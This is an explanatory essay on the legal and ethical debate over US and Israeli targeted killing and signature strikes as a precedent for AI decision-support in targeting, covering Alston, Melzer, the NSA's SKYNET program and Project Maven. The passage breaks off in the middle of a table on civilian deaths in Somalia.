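# The targeted killing debate as a precedent for disputes over AI-assisted targeting

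## How the law was applied to targeted killing, 2001–2010

Targeted killing is a state's premeditated killing of a person selected in advance who is not in its custody. States have used snipers, car bombs, poison and missiles fired from drones. No treaty defines the term. Philip Alston, a law professor who was UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2004 to 2010, used nearly the same definition in *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process* (2010). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, also applies the term to killings by armed groups in its casebook entry *Targeted killings*.

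An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks possible targets, while a person decides whether to attack. The debate over targeted killing is a natural precedent for disputes about such software because in both cases a state gathers information about people from a distance, infers that one of them is an enemy fighter, and kills that person based on the inference, often without showing outsiders the evidence. The earlier debate also left behind a vocabulary. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* (Blank, 2023) lists "kill lists" and "killer drones" alongside signature strikes, which are strikes on unidentified people chosen because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to fighters.

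### From denial to open policy

Governments that killed selected enemies abroad used to deny it, and other governments condemned them when the denial failed. In 1988 Israeli commandos killed Khalil al-Wazir, a leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, in Tunisia. The UN Security Council condemned the raid and the US State Department called it a "political assassination". Alston recalled the episode in his May 2010 study of targeted killings for the UN Human Rights Council. Most of that study appears in a handbook of his findings, *Use of Force During Armed Conflict* (2016).

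In 2000, early in the second Palestinian uprising, Israel became the first state to drop its denials and made public a policy of killing alleged terrorists in the occupied territories. The phrase "targeted killing" then came into common use. The United States followed two years later. On 3 November 2002 a Predator drone, reportedly flown by the CIA, fired a Hellfire missile in Yemen and killed Ali Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, an alleged al-Qaeda leader, and five other men. Sweden's foreign minister criticised the strike, but Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, praised it on television within days. By mid-2010 the reported number of CIA drone strikes had passed 120, according to Raja's *UN expert criticises targeted killings, US drone attacks*, and estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan ranged from about 20 to many hundreds.

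### Three legal questions

Davis, McNerney and Greenberg describe the law as a series of interlocking "gates" that a drone killing must pass. Most of the argument was about three of them, and a state must pass each one separately.

The first question is whether a state may use force on another state's territory. The UN Charter forbids it, with two relevant exceptions. A state may use force if the other state consents. It may also act in self-defence against an armed attack if the other state is responsible for that attack or is unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its soil, but the force must be necessary and proportionate to the defence. These exceptions settle only whether the force is lawful between the two states. The person targeted has separate rights, which the host government cannot waive by consenting.

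The applicable law depends on whether there is an armed conflict. If there is, international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies alongside human rights law, and where the two differ the more specific rule prevails. If there is not, only human rights law governs the killing. Alston insists in his study that whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts, whatever a government declares. Fighting between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict only if the group is organised enough to be a party and the violence is well above the level of riots and isolated attacks.

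Before 2001, governments had usually been reluctant to say they were in an armed conflict. Britain in Northern Ireland and Russia in Chechnya both insisted that their enemies were criminals. After 2001, governments had a reason to claim they were at war, because doing so seemed to loosen the rules on killing. The Bush administration claimed to be in an international armed conflict with al-Qaeda, which Alston called legally incorrect because only states can be parties to one. He also doubted that the United States was in any armed conflict with al-Qaeda outside Afghanistan and Iraq. Some of the "associated forces" Washington named seemed to him to be a few individuals inspired by al-Qaeda rather than groups.

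The next question is whether the person was a lawful target. In armed conflict, the answer starts from distinction, the rule that attacks may be aimed only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they are directly participating in hostilities. Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, wrote in a report collected in *Unlawful Killings during Armed Conflict* that when in doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is a civilian.

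An attack on a lawful target must also satisfy the rules of proportionality and precautions. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm before and during the attack, which includes calling it off when a mistake becomes apparent. It may therefore be unlawful to attack a correctly identified commander while the commander is in a crowded apartment block.

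Raja reports Alston's position that, outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only to protect life, and only if nothing short of killing, such as capture, would remove the threat. Proportionality also has a different meaning in human rights law, where it compares the force used with the danger the suspect poses. Killing can never be the sole aim of the operation.

One case shows how much the results can differ. In May 2005 a CIA drone reportedly killed Haitham al-Yemeni, an alleged senior al-Qaeda figure, at Toorikhel in Pakistan. According to the letter Alston sent Washington that August, reprinted in *Use of Force During Armed Conflict*, American personnel had watched him for more than a week, hoping he would lead them to Osama bin Laden. After Pakistan arrested another suspected leader, the Americans reportedly decided to kill al-Yemeni because they feared he would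 go into hiding.

The strike looks unlawful under human rights law. Fear of losing a man's trail is not a threat to anyone's life, and Pakistan's arrest of the other suspect a month before suggests that capture was at least worth trying. The same facts can support the strike under humanitarian law. If there was an armed conflict and al-Yemeni was a fighter in it, nobody had to show that he was about to attack, and the week of surveillance counts as a precaution. Alston asked which law the United States thought applied, what safeguards it had used, why it had killed rather than captured him, and whether Pakistan had consented. The United States replied that operations in its armed conflict with al-Qaeda lay outside his mandate. Alston objected that a government could then kill anyone and end the inquiry by calling him an enemy combatant.

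### Melzer's two models

Nils Melzer, a Swiss lawyer at the ICRC, made the argument most systematically in *Targeted Killing in International Law* (2008). He sorted the rules into two models and examined what each would require of the same operation.

Melzer's law-enforcement model applies whenever a state uses force outside the conduct of hostilities, which can include police work during a war. The killing must have a basis in domestic law, and its purpose must be to prevent an unlawful attack on human life, not to punish. It must be strictly necessary at the moment of the shot, meaning that arresting or wounding the person would not be enough, and the whole operation must have been planned to make lethal force less likely. Melzer thought a deliberate killing could meet these conditions in very rare cases. The usual example is a suicide bomber about to detonate a bomb. Alston's wording was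 stricter. He held that a premeditated killing by law-enforcement officials cannot be legal. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an officer who shoots the bomber is trying to prevent the explosion.

The hostilities model covers combat operations in an armed conflict. It requires that the target not be protected from direct attack and that the killing be expected to bring a concrete military advantage that no equivalent non-lethal step would bring. Attackers must take precautions against error, and civilian harm must not be excessive. They must hold fire if the target surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and they may not use methods such as poison or treachery.

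The models are useful for thinking about AI because they separate the legal setting from the equipment. Software that correctly identifies a person helps to meet one condition of the second model, but does not show that the second model applies.

### Who counts as a fighter

The hostilities model leans heavily on the idea of direct participation, which the treaties leave undefined. The ICRC spent several years consulting experts on it and then published its own view, Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance does not bind states. For a civilian's act to count as direct participation it must pass three tests:

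- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to hurt the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the harm follows in one causal step, or the act is an integral part of a specific coordinated operation that causes it.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is designed to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

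Planting a roadside bomb meets all three criteria for direct participation. In Melzer's account, assembling one in a workshop generally does not meet the second, because somebody else still has to plant it. Participation includes preparing for the specific act, travelling to it and returning from it, after which the civilian regains protection.

That would let forces attack a full-time guerrilla only while he was fighting, so Melzer added a second category. A member of an organised armed group has a "continuous combat function" if his lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities, and opposing forces may attack him at any time while he keeps that role. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and members of the group's political wing do not qualify. Heyns wrote that belonging to the opposing side is never enough to make someone a target, and that the person must at least belong to its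 armed forces. Scoring people by their links to an armed group is therefore a looser test than the law requires, unless those links are good evidence of a combat role.

Alston called the approach correct in general but worried that a continuous combat function turns conduct into a status, so that a man who has quit may still be on the list. The treaties allow attacks on a civilian only "for such time" as he takes part. Alston argued that states using the category would have to show that their evidence was strong. Military lawyers found the category too narrow. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian forces' legal branch, objected that an army cook is a lawful target while an insurgent group's cook is a protected civilian. Alston accepted that this was unequal but answered that the inequality is there to protect civilians.

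The US government read the rule more broadly, since it said it could target Afghan drug traffickers with links to the insurgency. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, later contrasted the guidance with the Defense Department's law of war manual. He framed the difference as one between a private organisation and a state that had been at war for more than fifteen years.

The fiercest dispute was over the guidance's ninth section, where Melzer wrote that even against a lawful target, the force used must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. On this view, soldiers who could arrest an unarmed fighter at no additional risk should give the fighter a chance to surrender.

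W. Hays Parks, a retired US Marine colonel who had long advised the Pentagon on the law of war, criticized the section in a 2010 article whose title included the words "no mandate, no expertise". He argued that no treaty contains such a rule and that soldiers have always been free to attack enemy soldiers, even sleeping or retreating ones, unless they have surrendered or are incapacitated. In his view, the section imposed a police standard on combat, where troops could not apply it. Melzer answered the same year that he had based the limit on military necessity and humanity, both old principles of the law of war, and not on human rights law. He said the limit did not ask soldiers to accept more danger and would restrict them mainly where their force already controls the ground, as an occupying army does.

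Parks had the stronger argument on treaty text, and Melzer's reply concedes most battlefield cases to him. But whether lethal force must be necessary matters much more in targeted killing, where the attacker often has days to decide. Alston wrote that humanitarian law is no more permissive than human rights law, because it too requires that lethal force be necessary. His claim holds only if something like Melzer's ninth section is right.

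### The Israeli Supreme Court

The Israeli Supreme Court had already reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in December 2006. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had petitioned it to declare the whole policy of targeted killing illegal. Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, wrote the main opinion. He refused to declare all such killings lawful or all of them unlawful, and told the army to judge each case individually.

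The court treated members of terrorist organisations as civilians who lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. It interpreted "direct part" more broadly than Melzer later would. It counted people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out as direct participants, but not people who only sell food or give money. It also held that a person who joins an armed organisation and stays in it does not regain protection by resting between operations.

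Barak then set conditions for targeted killing. The army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it carries a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill if a less harmful means is available, so it must arrest a suspect for trial if its soldiers can do so without undue risk to themselves. Harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After each attack there must be a thorough, independent investigation of whether the army hit the right person and why, and compensation for harm to innocent civilians in suitable cases.

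The condition about less harmful means resembles Melzer's ninth section, but Barak took it from Israeli domestic law and thought it especially suited to occupation, where the army controls the territory, so courts elsewhere need not follow him. His requirements for proof and investigation apply more readily elsewhere because they concern any decision to kill a named person. They also depend on there being few enough names that someone has time to examine each one.

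### Koh's defence and Alston's study

The United States gave no comparable account until 25 March 2010, when Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, addressed the American Society of International Law. Koh had earlier been a severe critic of the Bush administration. Dworkin (2010), in *Obama Administration Announces Legal Basis for Drone Attacks*, called the speech the first legal defence of the policy. Koh (2010), in *The Obama Administration and International Law*, justified the policy by citing an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and the right of self-defence. The domestic legal basis was Congress's 2001 authorisation of force.

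Koh answered four objections. He rejected the charge that singling out a leader is itself unlawful, saying that members of an enemy armed group are lawful targets and recalling that American airmen shot down the Japanese admiral who had planned Pearl Harbor. He answered complaints about drones by saying that targeting rules "do not turn on the type of weapon system used", and that advanced technology can improve intelligence and spare civilians. He told those who wanted some legal process for the target that a state in an armed conflict or acting in lawful self-defence need not provide it before firing, and that American procedures for identifying targets were "extremely robust". He also denied that a lawful wartime strike breaches the domestic ban on assassination.

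The first two answers are strong on their own terms, but the third depends entirely on procedures that Koh did not describe. Raja reports that Alston called the speech "evasive" in a broadcast interview and summed up its message as a request for trust.

Alston's study followed in May. He accepted that in armed conflict states may kill selected fighters, and civilians directly participating in hostilities, if the killing is militarily necessary and meets the rules on proportionality and precautions. Outside armed conflict, he thought a drone killing was "almost never likely to be legal". In his view, CIA officers who carried out strikes did not commit a war crime merely by being civilians, but they lacked a soldier's immunity and could be charged with murder in the country where the killing took place. Anyone who carried out or authorised a strike that violated humanitarian law could be prosecuted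 for war crimes.

He agreed with Koh about the weapon itself, and saw no legal difference between a missile fired from a drone and one fired from a helicopter. He worried that killing without risk to their own forces would tempt commanders to read the rules too loosely, and that operators working through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality. He also answered the claim that drones are precise, arguing that a strike is only as accurate as the intelligence behind it. In Afghanistan he had found that even troops on the ground acted on false information.

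This part of the exchange is the most relevant to AI. Koh's argument that the same rules apply regardless of the weapon fits a new way of delivering a missile. But decision-support software is used earlier, when analysts decide whom to target, and Alston's concern about the evidence applies fully to that decision.

Without disclosure, Alston wrote, states operate in an "accountability vacuum", because nobody outside can check whether a killing was lawful. He accepted that governments might have to protect sources and tactics. Subject to that, the study called on them to make public:

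- the full legal basis for their targeted killings, including their reading of the disputed rules
- their criteria for direct participation in hostilities
- the bases on which they select specific targets
- their safeguards: reliable information with checks against faulty evidence, adequate intelligence on weapon effects and on civilians nearby, a proportionality assessment for every individual strike, and the ability to abort when an error becomes apparent
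- their measures for investigating alleged unlawful killings and for prosecuting or extraditing those responsible
- whom they have targeted and with what outcome, including civilian deaths and injuries

In a 2009 report on the United States, he had also asked why the country killed particular people instead of capturing them, whether the state where each killing took place had consented, and how officials later checked their legal and factual analysis and corrected errors. These questions apply whatever kind of machine finds the target or fires the missile.

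The CIA was already far from meeting them. In March 2010, it responded to a lawsuit seeking the legal basis for its alleged killings by saying it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any records on the subject.

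## Signature strikes, secrecy and the first warnings about machines, 2010–2017

The CIA's refusal to discuss its records also hid a change in whom it was killing. American officials had picked out al-Harithi and al-Yemeni by name. By 2010 most American drone strikes were signature strikes, on people whom nobody had identified. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor then at Melbourne, cited a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of 500 "militants" whom drones killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for anyone to have known their names beforehand.

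### What the operators saw and what they inferred

Analysts preparing a strike on a named person build a case that the person is an enemy fighter and then try to find them. For a signature strike, they use video and phone data to watch what people do, and infer from this behavior that the people are fighters. They may never learn the names, even after the strike.

President George W. Bush loosened the rules in early 2008. According to *New York Times* reporting quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), operators no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity. For instance, they could hit a convoy that looked like that of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. When the CIA's deputy director told Barack Obama that the agency could see military-age men linked to terrorist activity without knowing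 who they were, Obama reportedly said this was not good enough. He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan and approved them for Yemen in April 2012.

ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* lists other signatures that officials described to reporters, including assembling a car bomb, travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, "consorting" with known militants, and being in a large group of armed men. On the record, the government spoke only of known individuals. When John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, was asked about signature strikes in 2012, he replied that he had been talking about strikes on specific people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*.

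Because of this secrecy, the best evidence of how operators read behaviour comes from Afghanistan, where the US military investigated some of its own mistakes. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles drive down a mountain road several miles from an American ground unit. The crew took the vehicles for a convoy, cylindrical objects for rifles, adolescents for "military-aged males" and prayer for a sign of the Taliban. Three hours of video gave them more behaviour to interpret but did not establish who was in the vehicles. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people. The crew saw that the victims were civilians, including women and children, only after the smoke cleared.

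Even a strike on a named person could go wrong when the evidence was a pattern of phone use. In September 2010, American aircraft bombed a convoy in Takhar province to kill Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor. They instead killed a parliamentary candidate's election agent, Zabet Amanullah, and nine campaign workers. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network traced the error to a reliance on phone tracking. "We were not tracking the names," someone involved told her, "we were targeting the telephones." The NATO-led force continued to insist that it had killed the right man.

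### Heller's classification

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, asked which of the reported signatures could justify a strike. He began by arguing that a state's right of self-defence does not by itself make a killing lawful.

For each of about 14 signatures, he then asked whether the behaviour, if it occurred, would make the person a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that it was occurring, according to a UCLA International Institute (2013) report of his lecture on the article. The strike is lawful only if both answers are yes.

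In his view, transporting weapons was an adequate signature, but merely carrying one was not, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. "Facilitating" terrorist activity was possibly adequate, depending on what American officials meant by it. Guiding fighters or bringing them ammunition during combat is direct participation in hostilities, while recruiting, financing, feeding or lodging them is not. Being a military-aged male in an area of known terrorist activity was inadequate, and so was associating with known militants, because relatives, shopkeepers and journalists also do that.

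Heller thought the evidence was often the weaker part of the case for a signature strike. To confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts usually have to follow that person over time and combine intercepted communications with human sources. Signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-level people, on whom agencies seldom spend that effort, and often took place where the United States had few intercepts or informants. International law also sets no agreed level of certainty for deciding that someone is a member. Heller concluded that most of the signature strikes that humanitarian law allows would breach human rights law if they were carried out outside armed conflict.

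Robert Clarke, a reader of Heller's announcement, agreed that prosecuting the drone operator would probably lead nowhere, but asked whether the people who had set up the programme might be to blame. He recalled that at the High Command trial after the Second World War, the evidence against the German general Walter Warlimont included his part in setting the criteria for killing captured commandos. Heller seems to have deferred the question. It will matter for targeting software, because there too somebody chooses the criteria long before anybody approves a strike.

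### Can conduct show membership?

Defenders of signature strikes answered that armies have always chosen targets by conduct and appearance. *I Might Need You To Kill* (2013), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that soldiers in an ordinary battle do not know the names of the people shooting back, and that humanitarian law does not require them to. It added that where insurgents wear no uniform, attackers have to infer membership from what people do. Philip Mudd, a former CIA counterterrorism official quoted in the essay, said the strikes also made armed groups so suspicious of informers that they turned on their own members.

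The point about names is legally correct. But soldiers wear uniforms to distinguish themselves from civilians, and driving in a group with rifles does little to distinguish fighters from civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas. CNAS conceded most of this, writing that the real problem is which behaviour makes someone a target and that establishing it takes several kinds of intelligence over a long period. The defence therefore works best where the attacker has watched someone long enough to see the lasting combat role that Melzer's guidance requires, and is weak for the unknown men in trucks whom the strikes often hit.

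Heller's two questions apply directly to an AI decision-support system that infers membership from data. But the question about behaviour is harder to answer when a program combines dozens of weak indicators into one score, because there may be no particular act that a lawyer could call direct participation.

The US National Security Agency was already testing a program of this kind. Its leaked slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describe searching about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan for any used in the same way as a handful belonging to known couriers. The slides give a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent at a setting that missed half of the known couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that this rate would mean about 99,000 innocent phone users were flagged. Press reports also cited a rate of 0.008 per cent, which would mean about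 4,400.

Nobody has publicly tied a strike to a SKYNET ranking. The slides singled out Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist whose work brought him into contact with al-Qaeda, but The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) found that he was apparently already on a terrorism watch list. Zaidan later sued, arguing that the software had put him on a kill list, but a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculative in *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018). The false alarm rates matter even if analysts used the ranking only for leads. Couriers are so rare that if 1,000 of those phones had belonged to couriers, the program would have correctly flagged about 500 and wrongly flagged some 99,000 others.

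### Do drones make killing too easy?

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former Air Force officer, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that states can have a duty to use drones. He reasoned that it is wrong to order people to take a deadly risk that the mission does not require. If an army would send a robot to defuse a bomb, it should for the same reason send a drone instead of a pilot, provided that the mission is just and the drone does the job as well. Strawser also thought drones could spare civilians, because their operators can watch for longer and do not have to fire in fear for their own lives.

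Others worried about the decision to use force. Alston's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), written three months after his study of targeted killings, warned that leaders who risk no soldiers may find it easier to start an armed conflict, and that protecting one side's forces may raise the danger to civilians on the other. Seven years later an American judge, Janice Rogers Brown, wrote in *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* that the advantages of drones encourage the use of force. Strawser had replied to this kind of objection that it would count against any equipment that protects soldiers, and that a guess about future wars is a poor reason to endanger a pilot today.

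American drones struck Pakistan hundreds of times between 2004 and 2018, but counts of civilian deaths differ widely, so the strikes are a weaker test than their number would suggest.

| Who counted | Civilian deaths | Strikes covered |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 64–116 | Pakistan and other places outside areas of active hostilities, 2009–2015 |
| Long War Journal | 158 | Pakistan |
| New America | 245–303 | Pakistan |
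| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 424–969 | Pakistan |

The government's figure also covers countries such as Yemen and Somalia, so the gap is larger than it looks. The Bureau estimated between 380 and 801 civilian deaths for roughly the same places and years.

The estimates differ partly because few independent reporters could enter the tribal areas, so the outside groups relied heavily on press reports that quoted unnamed officials. The Bureau also sent researchers to the field and gave more weight to local accounts. Victims were also rarely identified. Alston cited a BBC finding that more than 700 people had died in drone attacks between January 2009 and June 2010, and that Pakistani or American authorities had positively identified victims in fewer than a dozen instances. New America put several hundred of the dead in a separate "unknown" category rather than guess, which is partly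 why its civilian figure is low.

The groups also disagreed over who was a civilian. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. The administration denied this when it published its own figures in 2016, and said it had intelligence that outsiders lacked. Former Air Force personnel told the court in the *Jaber* case that they had seen deaths deliberately misclassified as "enemy kills".

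If the *Times* was right, the official count could not show that signature strikes were accurate. An operator who assumed that a man was a fighter because of his age and location would have fired on that assumption, and officials would then have counted him as a fighter on the same assumption. Any army that tests targeting software against its own earlier labels faces the same problem.

The figures give Strawser some support. Even the Bureau's highest estimate of civilian deaths is about a quarter of its highest estimate of all deaths, and the alternatives could be bloody too. CNAS describes a 2008 ground raid from Afghanistan that killed at least several civilians, and a 2011 border clash in which NATO aircraft killed as many as two dozen Pakistani soldiers. But the comparison holds only if the United States would have attacked anyway, and Alston worried that without drones it might often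 have done nothing. Brown puts the number of counterterrorism strikes at about 50 under Bush and 473 between 2009 and 2015. That growth is consistent with Alston's worry but doesn't prove it, since the war in Afghanistan was also escalating.

Strawser's argument is sound once a mission has been justified, but it does not show whether having drones led officials to justify more missions. Software that makes targets easier to find raises the same question. An army could make each strike more accurate and still kill more civilians in total if it carried out more strikes.

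### Rules without outside review

In May 2013 Obama approved guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatants would be harmed, and it allowed killing only when officials judged capture infeasible. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Currier (2023), in *After Action*, argued that American drone practice and officials' careful legal manoeuvring had created an unprecedentedly broad allowance for using force in self-defence against imminent threats.

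The guidance was stricter than humanitarian law, which does not require near certainty that no civilian will die. According to leaks at the time, signature strikes would decline but continue in Pakistan. The government kept the text secret until 2016, when it released a redacted copy after a lawsuit. Because the guidance was presidential policy, the next president could drop it, and Donald Trump replaced it with looser rules in 2017.

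Obama's executive order of July 2016 required the director of national intelligence to publish each year the number of strikes outside areas of active hostilities and the number of combatants and non-combatants killed in them. This met a small part of Alston's disclosure list. The first release gave totals for seven years without dates or places, so nobody could check it against a particular strike. The Trump administration did not publish the report due in 2018, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement. Congress had by then ordered a similar report from the Defense Department, but that law did not cover the CIA.

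Families who went to court were no more successful. In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, preached against al-Qaeda in the Yemeni village of Khashamir. Days later, three young men came looking for him, and he met them outside the mosque with his relative Waleed, a policeman. Four missiles killed all five men. The family alleged that this was a signature strike on the three strangers, and that Yemeni forces could have stopped them at checkpoints or sent soldiers from a base less than three kilometres away. Yemen's government paid the family about $55,000 in condolence money, but the United States never acknowledged the strike.

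The family asked an American court only to declare the killings unlawful. On 30 June 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the political question doctrine, which leaves certain decisions to the president and Congress, barred it from reviewing the strike. In an earlier case over the bombing of a Sudanese factory, the same court had ruled that judges may decide whether the government has legal authority to act, but not whether a particular attack was mistaken or unjustified. The *Jaber* court added that judges cannot enforce rules for drone strikes just because a president has published them.

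Brown wrote the court's opinion and then a separate one criticising the law she had just applied. She pointed out that the factory case concerned a single attack, while the drone programme was a standard procedure that the government would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. She saw little oversight inside the executive and called congressional oversight "a joke". She noted that courts in other democracies seemed to do more, citing the Israeli judgment of 2006.

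The court did not decide whether the strike was lawful, and its ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. But its reasoning does not depend on the use of drones, so an American court that refuses to review whether officials were wrong to fire will probably also refuse to review whether they were misled by faulty output from a computer program.

### The same authors turn to machines

Alston devoted much of his August 2010 report to armed robots. He still wanted answers on targeted killing, and noted that American special forces in Afghanistan had worked from a list of some 2,000 names without any public account of how people were added or removed. He similarly feared that nobody would be able to trace a wrongful death caused by a robot to a responsible person. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, the blame might fall on the programmer, the officer who approved the program, the commander,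 or a soldier who could have stepped in but did not.

He was also sceptical about supervision. He cited research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled two unmanned aircraft at once, and he expected lethal errors to rise as each person oversaw more machines. But he also saw real advantages in robots, which have no need to shoot first to save themselves and can record what they do.

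Alston asked the UN Secretary-General to convene soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to propose rules. He wanted them to consider safety standards at least as high as those for comparable manned systems, reliability tests before deployment, and recording equipment that would let investigators reconstruct a killing. He also wanted them to decide whether states should ever fully automate lethal force. An army could apply his requests for testing and recording almost word for word to a program that only recommends targets.

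Alston's successor, Heyns (2013), went further in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which dealt with autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments that could build them said they had no plans to use them. Heyns answered that armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once that offered an advantage. He asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using autonomous weapons until there was an international framework for them, and he repeated Alston's call for an expert panel. He did not ask for a permanent ban, because he took seriously the argument that such weapons might save lives.

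Melzer addressed the subject the same year in a study for the European Parliament, *Human rights implications of the usage of drones and unmanned robots in warfare*. He asked the European Union to make the rule of law for unmanned weapons a foreign policy priority and to start talks between governments to seek agreement on the rules for existing drones and on limits for increasingly autonomous weapons. He wanted the Union then to work towards a binding treaty or, failing that, a code of conduct. Of the three, only Melzer proposed covering drones and autonomous weapons in a single negotiation.

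All three wrote mainly about machines that fire, although programs such as SKYNET were already sorting people. Alston thought that when a human makes the final decision, responsibility is "generally readily determinable". But Heyns observed that a supervisor's power to override a robot may mean little if the machine acts too fast or the supervisor cannot see the information behind its choice, and that humans are then out of the loop in practice. An officer who approves a name from a ranked list has more time than that supervisor, but may be just as unable to see why the name is there.

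## AI that proposes targets: Project Maven and Lavender, 2017–2025

Four years after Heyns asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, American forces began running AI on drone video in Somalia, Iraq and Syria. Israeli intelligence officers later described a program that scored most people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. A person still decided whether to attack, so neither system was an autonomous weapon. But before that person saw a target, other people had made several of the choices that led to it being proposed.

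### From sensor data to a proposed target

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides AI-assisted targeting into stages. With the technical steps added, the sequence is roughly this:

1. Commanders and lawyers decide which class of people or objects they may lawfully attack, such as the fighters of a particular armed group.
2. They choose how to sort people into or out of that class. Soldiers can do it on the spot, analysts can do it from files, or software can do it with an analyst checking.
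3. Developers give the program examples that people have already labelled, such as drone images with the vehicles marked or the phone records of known fighters. The program adjusts its calculations until its answers match the labels.
4. The program applies those calculations to new data and gives each object or person a score. Anything above a threshold that somebody has set becomes a proposed target.
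5. An analyst accepts or rejects the proposal.
6. If the program picked a person out of records, the army still has to find that person and confirm that it has found the right one. A commander then weighs the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to attack.

People look at individual cases only in the last two steps. Those involved earlier set rules that the program will apply to thousands of cases.

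Most programs can't observe what makes someone a lawful target. One exception might be carrying ammunition for an armed group, which may itself make a person a target and which software might in principle detect. More often, the program relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, which correlate with being a target but don't make a person one. A uniform is a very good proxy. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, the program has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, 90 per cent of people who show all ten features on a list are targets, but the figure might be 70 per cent for people who show only eight.

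### Project Maven

Project Maven began as a plan to have AI search drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts its history. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, had the idea, and a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The deputy defence secretary approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

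The team met the deadline by introducing Maven in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. American forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, so the team was adding Maven to a campaign that already had its own rules and secrecy.

Special operations troops in Somalia at first found Maven's software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

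Google, an early contractor on Project Maven, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which puts drone, satellite, radar and text data on one screen. By 2022 an American army corps was using it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on the busiest day.

### The Barisha strike

On 26 October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

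Three farm labourers were inside, on their way home from an olive press. Two died. The third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

Maven detected a real vehicle that night, so it performed well by the measure engineers use. The mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, and nothing in the published account suggests that the software made that judgement. In the Uruzgan attack of 2010, a drone crew similarly watched real vehicles and misjudged who was in them. Better detection would not have prevented either mistake, and at Barisha, Maven's detection gave the commander another possible target.

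### What happened in Somalia

Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
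|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

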